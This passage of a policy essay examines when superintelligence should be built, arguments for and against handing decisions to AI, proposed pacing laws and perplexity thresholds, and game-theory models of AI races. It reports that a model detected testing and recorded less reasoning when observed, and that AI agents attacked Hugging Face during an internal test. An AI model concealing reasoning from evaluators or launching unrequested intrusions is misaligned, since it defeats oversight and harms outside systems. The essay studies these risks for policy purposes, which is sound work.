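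Suppose the risk is 20% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year of research lowers the risk by two percentage points, but the deaths during that year offset almost all of the benefit, so the best delay is about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the same research lowers it by five points in the first year, and the best delay is a little over nine years. Bostrom finds that the best delay is typically less than ten years. An early launch is favoured if research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slow, because waiting achieves little.

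The assumed death rate makes delay look more harmful than it is. Each year 62 million people die, which is about 0.8% of the world's population and less than a third of the rate in the model. The rates differ because most people die in old age, whereas the model gives everyone the same chance of dying each year. With the actual rate, the best delay in the 20% example grows from eight months to roughly ten years. Bostrom's reasoning still holds after this correction, but it supports waiting much longer than his paper suggests.

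#### Whose interests count

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people alive now. He notes that in 2003, when he also counted future generations, he found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. In a preface to the online version, he asks readers not to dwell on the exact numbers and says that a full answer would need factors he left out. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, while selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more.

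People alive today also have different interests. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom thinks they should prefer to have superintelligence sooner. This is a good reason not to let either a few healthy, wealthy people insist on a long delay or a few executives choose an early launch for everyone else. No developer has asked the public which risk people would accept.

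#### A pause just before the launch

Bostrom recommends speed only up to a point, though Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, condemns his paper as a case for accelerating AI. In many of the paper's scenarios, developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of AGI, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest during this pause, because researchers could then study the actual system and use its help. Developers would launch the system early if it passed its tests and wait longer if it kept failing.

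The plan needs tests developers can trust and a decision-maker willing to act on the results. In 2026, neither was reliable. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. Releasing a more capable system under the same uncertainty would be far more dangerous.

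The starting risk may also be high. Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the US government's main AI agency until 2026 and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50% if people built AI as fast as they could. He explains why in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). A takeover might not kill everyone, so his figure does not fit Bostrom's model exactly. If it did, the best choice under the model would be to wait at least nine years at the rate of progress in the example above.

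Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. It might exempt the military and so push AI work into secret programmes, or come too early and leave people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended. These are serious objections to a badly designed pause, and they apply to the short pause Bostrom recommends as well as to a long one.

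### Should AI systems take charge?

Michael Druggan is one of the few people who argue openly for handover, which means giving AI systems the authority to make society's main decisions. *AI 161 part 2* quotes him as saying that in his ideal future people live peacefully alongside superintelligence, but that superintelligence is valuable enough to be worth the risk of human extinction.

A more widely appealing argument starts from what people want for themselves. Governments make avoidable mistakes, and a superintelligence that shared human goals could predict a policy's effects far better than any minister. Someone who cares about results should therefore prefer to let the superintelligence decide.

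The journalist Ezra Klein, in *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, presents this as a hypothetical bargain. Americans could press a red button that would make China the supreme power for good, far beyond anything they could match or even understand. In return, they would get new medicines, cheap energy and more wealth than ever. Klein thinks the future that many AI developers hope for is an extreme version of this bargain, with AI in China's place.

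#### The debate of autumn 2026

On 22 October, Dean Ball gave a lecture at Harvard that started a public dispute about handover to AI. He said that many people in the AI industry quietly expect AI to take over most important decisions and regard this as the best outcome available. OpenAI published the written version, *The Silent Consensus*, as his personal view. In it, Ball describes how this could happen without anyone planning it. AI does a company's research, negotiates its contracts and invests its money better than people could. Human managers then only slow the company down, so its owners have a strong reason to remove them. If competition forces every company to do the same, people lose control of the economy and may then lose political power.

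Several prominent developers rejected handover in the following weeks:

- **Jan Leike**, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, denied and disavowed the consensus that Ball described, thezvi reports.
- **Boaz Barak**, a computer scientist, wants people to keep control by using AI to monitor AI. Systems that follow human intentions would have to stay ahead of those that do not, and keep them too weak to endanger the world. By thezvi's account, Barak thinks the present course will fail, and his plan needs a limit on the pace of progress that he does not know how to set.
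- **Alexandr Wang**, the head of AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" and asked the industry to question whether superintelligence is inevitable, Common Dreams reported. The statistician Will Fithian objected that Wang never said Meta would slow down.
- **Dario Amodei** replied on 25 November to claims that Anthropic wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He called this "absurd", according to Jolyen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Rejects Claims AI Should Replace Human Control*.

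These statements weaken Ball's claim about what developers want, though the claim is hard to prove or disprove because, by his account, the consensus is mostly unspoken. They do not affect his argument about competition, which holds even if everyone involved opposes the outcome. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist, made the same point to Rob Wiblin, saying that competition could push people out of decisions even if each person's AI served that person perfectly. Duvenaud thinks liberal democracy arose because states competing with one another needed educated, free citizens. If AI did the work instead, states would have less reason to listen to their citizens.

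Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that developers have no real plan to avoid handover. He argues that every proposed alternative, except not building superintelligence, is either worse or too unstable to last.

Even the developers' own plans offer some support for this. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that Leike hopes to build a model that his team would trust "more than ourselves" to do alignment research well. Giving an AI this job is very different from letting it govern a country. But alignment research determines how far people can trust every later system, so if people cannot check the AI's results, they have handed over one of the most important decisions.

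Mowshowitz's conclusion is too strong for AI that people can still understand. Keeping human managers puts a company at a competitive disadvantage only while its rivals are free to remove theirs. A law could require a person to approve large investments or dismissals at every company, much as labour laws stop firms from competing through longer working hours. His conclusion is more convincing for a superintelligence because, as Rost argues, people could not tell when to overrule it.

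Ball's own remedies would also require extensive government involvement. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he wants developers to stop making systems that could displace people, and would restrict knowledge of advanced AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalise the industry. He prefers agreements and incentives to direct regulation, which he fears would drive the work underground. The student magazine replies that his plan would create a monopoly that harms the public. The criticism is partly fair, because keeping AI under human control does not determine which humans control it.

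#### Would AI govern better?

Amodei objects to handover because he thinks good results do not make a government legitimate. He writes that supporters of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy, and that people should refuse to give up self-determination even if they were right. He does not object to AI driving cars or designing drugs, because people can still decide whether they want those tasks done.

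Someone who cares only about results may find this unconvincing, but they have a separate reason to refuse. A society that hands control to something much more capable than itself probably cannot take it back. If it waits, it can still hand over control later, once it has evidence that AI governs well. Waiting is therefore the better choice unless society would lose a great deal by delaying.

The deaths in Bostrom's argument are a reason to want the medicines that superintelligence might develop, but not a reason to give it authority, because an AI can develop a medicine without having the authority to approve it. It could also warn a government that a policy will fail and leave the choice to voters. People would lose something by sometimes ignoring good advice, but they would find out how good the advice was before they depended on it completely. Advice without authority is therefore better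 than handing over authority for as long as people can judge the results.

### Could AI spread as slowly as earlier technologies?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that both a halt and preparations for superintelligence rest on a mistake. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, with people and organisations in control throughout. They consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea. They argue that drastic measures to prevent it would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, and that societies should instead become better at withstanding accidents and misuse.

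*AI as Normal Technology* argues mainly that a new method changes little until people turn it into products and reorganise their work around them. Narayanan's slides on the paper use programming as an example. Language models are the method, and a code editor built on one is a product. Some people then use it to make simple apps, and only much later might everyone have software tailored to their own needs. A model can do well on tests long before it is useful in an office or hospital.

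Some of the evidence from 2026 fits this view. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their historical rate, yet Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing. Rodriguez, who wants AI development to slow down, agrees that people are nowhere near making full use of the models they already have.

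But AI can speed up its own development without spreading through the economy. Claude does most of the work on a quarter of Anthropic's research tasks, which required adoption only by Anthropic, the company that builds it. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms does not hold this process back. Some dangers do not depend on wide adoption either. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, which did not require Hugging Face to adopt them. Slow adoption is therefore likely to delay the benefits of AI more than its most serious risks.

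In September, Narayanan and Kapoor responded to that attack and similar incidents in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They blame poor security as well as poor alignment, and say that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the attack. Their original essay said that keeping control of AI would not require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They now write that controlling agents "is not a solved problem" and that future success depends on enough investment in research, usable tools and changes inside the companies. They remain cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with AI's capabilities.

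Their position is still a useful warning against treating every incident as the start of a takeover. It is less reliable as a forecast, because it now depends on investments that companies and governments have not yet made. It also allows for people gradually handing control to AI without ever deciding to. In an interview that *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* discusses, Narayanan described a fairly near future in which chief executives might leave most of their big decisions to AI.

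Narayanan and Kapoor want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do, and they think standards for how companies govern themselves are an important way to control the pace of frontier development. People who doubt that superintelligence is possible can therefore support some of the same laws as people who fear it.

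## Slowing development by law

Liability and company standards would affect the pace of frontier development only indirectly. Amodei wants the law to control it directly. Under his proposal, which he calls pacing the frontier, companies would keep building stronger models, but a public body could slow them down when safeguards fall behind.

Suppose a company never releases a model and uses it only to design its successor. A halt might forbid the company to train the model at all. A law that requires testing before release would not affect it. A pacing law would let the company train the model but require it to wait before using the model to design the next one.

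A law meant to slow development can end up stopping it. If the law blocks models above a certain capability until safeguards improve, and nobody finds better safeguards, development stops at that level. Developers could still build and sell models below it.

Amodei argues for going slower because careful work takes time, and he thinks the odds of disaster depend on how carefully people train models, look inside them and hold them back. He rejects the idea that the odds are fixed, like those of a dice roll. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this view without defending it. If aligning a superintelligence needs a discovery that nobody has made, a few extra months of careful work may not be enough.

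### The three steps of September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed three steps:

1. AI companies admit embedded evaluators.
2. Democratic governments and the industry work together to govern the pace of AI.
3. The United States seeks coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun the first step. Leicht and Singer, who study AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out three days later that the second step left most of the work undone.

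Leicht thought the industry must first agree on what to slow. It could limit what models can do, how much compute goes into research, or how a company divides its resources between running current models and developing new ones. Under a limit on compute, a company could comply by halving its research compute, then find a much better algorithm and improve its models as fast as before.

The companies would then need a way to check one another's compliance. Embedded evaluators could read internal logs and messages, or government agencies or rival companies could investigate. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies have signed a statement asking for tools to pace automated AI development. But Singer warned that the science of verification is young and that nobody yet knows what is technically possible.

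Finally, the government would have to want a slower pace. Leicht said it would need to remove legal barriers to cooperation between companies, write the agreed standard into law so that no company could abandon it, and eventually extend the standard to other countries. In September he saw little interest from President Trump and expected Congress to act too late. He also noted an argument that the president could use competition law to stop the companies from coordinating.

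### The five principles of November

Amodei's essay of 30 November outlines a law that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes its five principles. Amodei proposes the powers to block models and to impose a wait. The other entries in this table list what an agency would need to make the rules work.

| Principle | What an agency would have to measure | What it could forbid |
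|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | When a company starts to train or use a new frontier model, and whether its assessment is accurate | Starting without an assessment |
| Testing and auditing | What the model can do in biology, cybersecurity and national security, and whether people can control it | Training, internal use or release that poses an unacceptable risk |
| Embedded evaluators | What evaluators could see and what the company withheld | Shutting evaluators out |
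| Waiting period | Whether a model is much more capable than earlier ones, and what work it is doing | Using it to advance the next frontier models before the wait ends |
| Capability limits | How capable a model is and how good its safeguards are | Training or deployment above a threshold without matching safeguards |

**Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the alignment, monitoring and security of each new frontier model when they began training it, when they began using it internally, and before they released it. They would also report serious incidents. An agency would need to define "new model" clearly, since developers often continue training an old one.

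Mowshowitz supports independent audits of these assessments but asks who would choose the auditors and decide whether a report was good enough. He thinks a developer acting in bad faith could easily write a report that technically complied with the law. Anthropic already keeps two safety documents, one for California's SB 53 and its Responsible Scaling Policy, which he regards as the real one.

**Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Amodei's June proposal would have let the government block or reverse a release, and he now wants regulators to be able to block training and internal use too. The addition matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking an internal test, which a power over releases would not have covered.

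The hard part is deciding what counts as a failed test. To act on Britain's simulations of GPT-6 Astra, for example, an agency would have had to decide in advance what share of runs could end in an unrequested attack before the model failed the test, and whether to test with the developer's filters on. Mowshowitz notes that the major developers already test their models, so a legal requirement adds little unless a bad result has consequences.

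Amodei models embedded evaluators on banking supervision. The agency would depend on them for much of its information, but they would not block anything themselves. According to Mowshowitz, the developers have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The law could reduce this problem by punishing evaluators who leak. It is already a crime for American bank examiners to disclose their findings without permission.

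Amodei prefers capability limits to a cap on compute. A qualified agency, such as the federal AI testing centre, would set the thresholds, and he suggests no values. A limit on what models can do stays equally strict as algorithms improve, which is a good reason to prefer it. But a compute cap is easier to apply before training starts. To block training under a capability limit, the agency would have to forecast what the model could do or test it at intervals during the run.

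The agency would also have to decide when safeguards had improved enough to match a gain in capability. The two can't be measured in the same unit, but the agency could avoid comparing them by attaching a concrete condition to each threshold. For example, it might require a monitoring system that catches 99 out of 100 acts of sabotage that testers plant.

### How much would a waiting period slow development?

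Amodei opposes full recursive self-improvement but not using AI to help with research. To keep people involved, he would bar a much more capable model from working on its successors for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported. Anthropic's own wait is only 14 days, but he says even that stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

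Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model generation takes 120 days and a 75-day wait delays the next one by the full 75 days. The cycle becomes 195 days, so generations arrive about 38% less often. A developer that used to produce three a year would produce fewer than two.

In practice work would continue. The rule bars only the new model, so researchers could use the previous one, prepare data and try out ideas. If they work at a fraction *f* of their normal speed during the wait, the cycle lasts

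195 − 75*f* days.

| Research speed during the wait | Length of the cycle | Fall in the number of generations per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% of normal | 195 days | 38% |
| 50% of normal | 157.5 days | 24% |
| 80% of normal | 135 days | 11% |
| 100% of normal | 120 days | 0% |

The 80% row is probably closest to the situation in late 2026. Three model generations in a year, each making research 25% faster, would produce roughly the doubling that METR estimated for Anthropic. Researchers who had to go back to the previous model would then work at 80% of normal speed, so the 75-day wait would delay their research by only 15 days.

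The wait delays the next model more if a model suddenly speeds up research. Suppose the new model could build its successor in 12 days, while the previous model would need 120. With the rule, researchers would use the previous model for 75 days and complete 62.5% of the work, and the new model would finish the rest in less than five days. The successor would arrive after about 80 days instead of 12.

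But this protection lasts only for one generation. Once the new model's waiting period ended, the developer could use it to build several more generations at 12 days each, if they were no harder to build, while each of those went through its own waiting period. A waiting period therefore limits how quickly research can accelerate without capping its speed. To cap the speed, the agency would have to extend the wait or use its power to block training.

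The law's wording could weaken the waiting period further. If the 75 days ran from the end of training, a company that already spent 30 days testing each model would be delayed by only 45 more. The rule also covers only a "much more capable" model, in the words of Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, so a developer could avoid the wait by making many small improvements. The agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that went through the waiting period.

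### OpenAI's proposal and its measure

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what models do.

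Amodei wants to control how fast models improve, and would let a developer pass any threshold once its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI also asks how far AI should ever surpass people, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if nobody could understand it. Rost shares this worry about oversight. OpenAI's proposal is therefore more ambitious in principle, but much less complete. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal relies on standards shared between developers and, as Diario TI points out, gives government no specific role.

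#### What perplexity measures

OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one, and gives every possible next token a probability. If *pᵢ* is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N).

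A lower score means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a fair coin toss.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed the measure on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other techniques mainly make use of that intelligence. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the scores at which OpenAI saw new abilities. The probabilities below are geometric averages calculated from the formula.

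| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the right token | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Solving open mathematical problems |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Pachocki thinks AI could help produce many rapid advances in training as soon as 2027, and doubts that monitoring will keep up. He wants developers to agree not to pass a certain score until they reach a monitoring milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to current monitoring tools, which read the reasoning a model writes down.

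Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a measure of capability, because a better algorithm lowers perplexity even if the developer uses no more chips. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers it to compute alone for this reason. Developers can also track perplexity during training and stop before they reach a limit.

#### Where the measure fails

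Perplexity's most serious weakness is that it leaves out gains from reasoning. Pachocki, quoted in Mint's *Explained*, admits that letting a model reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still make its models much more capable. Epoch AI traced the recent acceleration in capabilities to reasoning models.

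Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. OpenAI calculates its scores on text from its internal codebase, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Other developers cannot use that text, and if OpenAI published it, they could train on it and get a better score without building a better model. Developers also divide text into tokens differently, and a model that reads longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions. An agency could solve much of this by testing every model on its own secret collection of text and calculating the score per character.

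A given perplexity score is hard to interpret because no score corresponds to a particular task. Pachocki says OpenAI could not foresee which abilities would appear at which level. Google DeepMind researchers say a low score does not prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

The lowest possible score is also unknown. Some text is unpredictable, so no model can reach zero. If the minimum were 0.6, an improvement from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third of the remaining avoidable error. If it were 0.3, the same improvement would remove about an eighth. A limit of 0.70 could therefore be close to the best achievable score or far from it.

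OpenAI sensibly proposes to use perplexity alongside other evaluations. An agency could use a falling score to decide when to test a model more closely, but a law that relied on the score alone would be easy to avoid. Amodei also welcomed the measure as a step towards a common scale.

### Who should decide the pace?

OpenAI says society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Altman called this "a very deep question" in a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor Altman says how society would decide. Amodei would give much of the decision to an expert agency acting under a law.

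Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, proposed in the magazine Noema in September 2026 that a citizens' assembly set the pace of AI development. In such an assembly, ordinary people chosen by lot hear from experts, discuss a question and reach a decision or recommendation. An assembly is well suited to one part of the problem, which is deciding how much risk to accept for how much benefit. That is a question of values, on which an engineer has no more authority than a nurse. Bostrom observed that the old and the sick have more to gain from speed than the young and healthy. A random sample would include all of these groups, and its members would have no shares to sell or election to win.

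An assembly is less suited to technical decisions, such as whether a model has passed a threshold, and it takes time. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, whose members included 99 people chosen at random, first met in October 2016. The abortion referendum that followed its recommendations took place 19 months later, in May 2018. At 120 days per generation, AI developers would produce almost five generations of models in that time.

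An assembly could still decide general rules in advance, such as the highest acceptable chance of a catastrophe, and leave an agency to turn them into thresholds and waiting times. The assembly would need legal authority, since companies and governments can ignore a recommendation.

### Objections

Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Some critics think the proposals go too far, and others think they would change too little.

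#### Companies would write their own rules

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argued that regulating companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and keep newcomers out, Freedom Bunker reported. Amodei's law would partly address this by exempting smaller companies. But a newcomer would face the full cost of the rules just as it became a serious competitor.

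Anthropic's record strengthens the objection. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI wrote on X that Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams, the draft would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it threatened imminent catastrophe. Amodei proposed something close to the opposite a month later.

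Anthropic's position on state laws has also changed. In June, Amodei and Anthropic wanted federal law to replace state rules on the safety matters it covered, but in November he wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. He also said that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued for harm.

To test Amodei's sincerity, Bullock suggests that someone draft the strong bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports the bill. Amodei has promised to make such legislation one of his top priorities. Whatever his motives, Congress can adopt a company's good idea without letting the company write the law.

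#### Nobody would check the regulator

Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off. Officials could misuse this power. A federal judge found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views, and an administration that could block training could punish a company less openly, by calling its next model unsafe.

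Congress could reduce this danger by listing the risks that justify an order, requiring the agency to publish its reasons, and making each order expire unless the agency renews it. Companies would also need a court that could rule within weeks, since a win after a year would not make up for the delay. The waiting period is the hardest part of the proposal to abuse, because it would apply automatically to every company. The power to extend it would need the same limits as the power to block a model.

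#### The limits would be too weak

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, called Amodei's waiting periods "too fast". He thinks nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, Common Dreams reported. The illustration above supports his criticism of the waiting periods, since a 75-day wait delays a developer by only 15 days when each model improves research modestly.

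Capability limits could be much stricter, because they could stop a model altogether. How strict they would be depends on thresholds that nobody has chosen. Westover and Sheffield's doubts about predicting a model's dangers also apply to choosing these thresholds, which is a good reason to set the first ones low, at a level of capability that people have already studied. The harm from a mistake would then be some delay.

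#### Development would move elsewhere

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic held back its next training run. According to Freedom Bunker, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Leicht warned that if even one major developer refuses to slow down, the world faces almost as much risk as before.

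The best argument for a federal law over voluntary restraint is that it would bind Google, Anthropic and OpenAI equally. Congress would have to define a frontier company by what its models can do, because a definition based on revenue or staff numbers could exempt a small company with a powerful model.

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei wants to pair it with export controls on chips and limits on China's remote use of data centres abroad. Mowshowitz supports three bills for this purpose: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. These measures could slow developers in China but would not make them more careful.

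### What the new Congress could pass

According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Democrats will hold at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats when the new Congress meets in January 2027. He thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the swing against the Republicans. In polling he cites, 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Four in five, including almost 80% of Republicans, want to keep safety rules even if they slow development.

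Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, a procedure that lets a minority block a vote. If every Democrat supported an AI bill, it would need four Republican votes. Wiblin thinks this is probably achievable, since Republican senators such as Josh Hawley have pressed for action on AI.

President Trump opposes binding rules and can veto any bill. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Senate Democrats could abolish the filibuster with a simple majority, but that would not help them override a veto.

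Wiblin describes four things Congress could do anyway. Two of them need no signature from the president:

- **Hold hearings.** The majority in each chamber controls its committees and can make company staff answer under oath. Members could ask which models the companies are training, how much compute they are using and which safety results they have kept secret.
- **Question and reject nominees.** The Senate must confirm senior officials, and 56 Democrats could vote down anyone whose views on AI they found unacceptable.
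- **Pass measures with wide support.** Wiblin thinks some could attract 70 to 90 senators, enough to override a veto. He suggests stronger export controls and a duty to protect model weights from theft, and sees signs of similar support for whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports.
- **Add provisions to bills that must pass.** The annual defence bill could include money for the federal AI testing centre, which would probably have to enforce any pacing law.

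Such a bill is harder to veto, but Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him nine days later. With a disputed AI provision, a future bill could lose some of the votes needed for an override.

The measure on model weights may be the most promising one for pacing. Wiblin suggests that Congress could require companies to fix their security before they train more powerful models. This would be a small version of Amodei's capability limits, since a developer could not train a more powerful model until a particular safeguard was in place. It also appeals to members of Congress who care more about Chinese theft than about loss of control.

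None of these measures would create a waiting period or let an agency block a dangerous model. Wiblin doubts they would be enough, and wants California to act until Congress can. He thinks a veto-proof majority for stronger rules would probably require another incident at least as shocking as the attack on Hugging Face. Legislators might then have only days or weeks to choose a response, so he urges people to draft good laws now. He expects the public to demand a ban on superintelligence at that point, and Congress might vote on one if no workable pacing bill were ready.

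## Does a rival's speed change the choice? Models of the race

Because an American pacing law would not bind Chinese developers, many opponents of slowing down think the United States should not pass one. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The rival will keep going, whatever the other country does.
2. The first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive advantage over all others.
3. Arriving second is worse than the extra risk that comes from hurrying.
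4. So holding back is irrational, even for a country that fears superintelligence.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States is "leading China, and all others". The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, used the race argument against the Statement on Superintelligence. It pointed to Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. The institute wrote that if the United States stopped alone, this would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes this passage and disputes it.

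The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether they are true. Much depends on the claim that coming first gives a country a decisive advantage. In most industries, a country that comes second can copy or buy the product, so it would have little reason to risk a catastrophe to come first.

### Three kinds of game

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two countries each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. Each country's payoff is a number that measures how good the result is for that country. A pair of choices is stable if neither country could get a higher payoff by changing only its own choice.

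| Result for a country | Payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | Payoff in a trust game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| It races and the rival holds back | 5 | 2 |
| It holds back and the rival races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. People who say the race is inescapable usually assume this structure, according to *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It quotes one of them, Hunter Ash, as writing that "there is no pause button".

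The payoffs for the trust game come from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024). A country still does better by racing if its rival races, but if the rival holds back, holding back gives the country 10 and racing only 2. The game has two stable outcomes, one where both countries hold back and one where both race, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is at least one in nine.

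Preemption means racing out of fear that the rival will get there first. It can happen even if one country does not want to race, as in this example with a leader and a laggard. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Laggard holds back | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader holds back** | 9, 2 | 5, 3 |
| **Leader races** | 7, 0 | 6, 1 |

The laggard always does better by racing. The leader would hold back if the laggard did, but it knows the laggard won't, so it races too. They get payoffs of 6 and 1 instead of 9 and 2. Roussel and colleagues use "preemption" for every game in which a race is the only stable result, so the prisoner's dilemma counts as one kind.

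### Cutting corners

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first formal model of a race to superintelligence. As Roussel and colleagues summarise it, competitors skimp on safety to get ahead, which makes a catastrophe more likely, and they skimp more when they know too much about one another's progress. One plausible reason is that a team that knows it is slightly behind can tell how much safety it must give up to take the lead, while a team that knows nothing about its rival might give up safety for no benefit.

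This result is awkward for anyone who wants rival states to be open with each other. Inspectors can reassure a country that its rival is keeping a promise, but they may also reveal how close the rival is to finishing. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager examined the role of information in a 2024 paper. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) lists that paper among studies showing how to promote cooperation, in this case by changing what competitors know. The effect probably depends on the kind of information. Knowing that a rival has stopped a dangerous project calms a race, but knowing that the rival is a month ahead may not.

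Abraham and colleagues at RAND also point out that the 2016 model does not explain why the competitors invest in the race at all. Explaining that requires a model that compares the prize with the danger.

### How bad must a catastrophe look before a state holds back?

Roussel and colleagues do this in a May 2026 paper. Most of the seven authors are philosophers, and two work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper has not been peer reviewed, but its mathematics is simple enough to check.

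Two states each choose to race or to pause. If a racing state wins, it builds superintelligence safely with probability *s* = 0.85, so there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. If a pausing state wins, there is no such risk. The payoffs are:

- 1 for winning safely
- 1 − *W* for losing to a rival whose system is safe, where *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all)
- −*C* for both states if there is a catastrophe.

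When the winner takes all, losing is worth 0, so *C* = 2 means that the drop in value from losing to a catastrophe is twice the drop from winning to losing.

A state's chance of winning depends on the capability gap between the two and on σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−gap/σ)).

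With σ = 0.1, a capability gap of 0.2 gives the leader an 88% chance of winning and the laggard 12%. Racing while a rival pauses has the same effect as gaining 0.15 in capability. In the formulas, this boost is *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ, which is 1.5 here. If the two states are equally capable, the boost raises the racing state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

Let *q* be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A state does better to pause beside a pausing rival if

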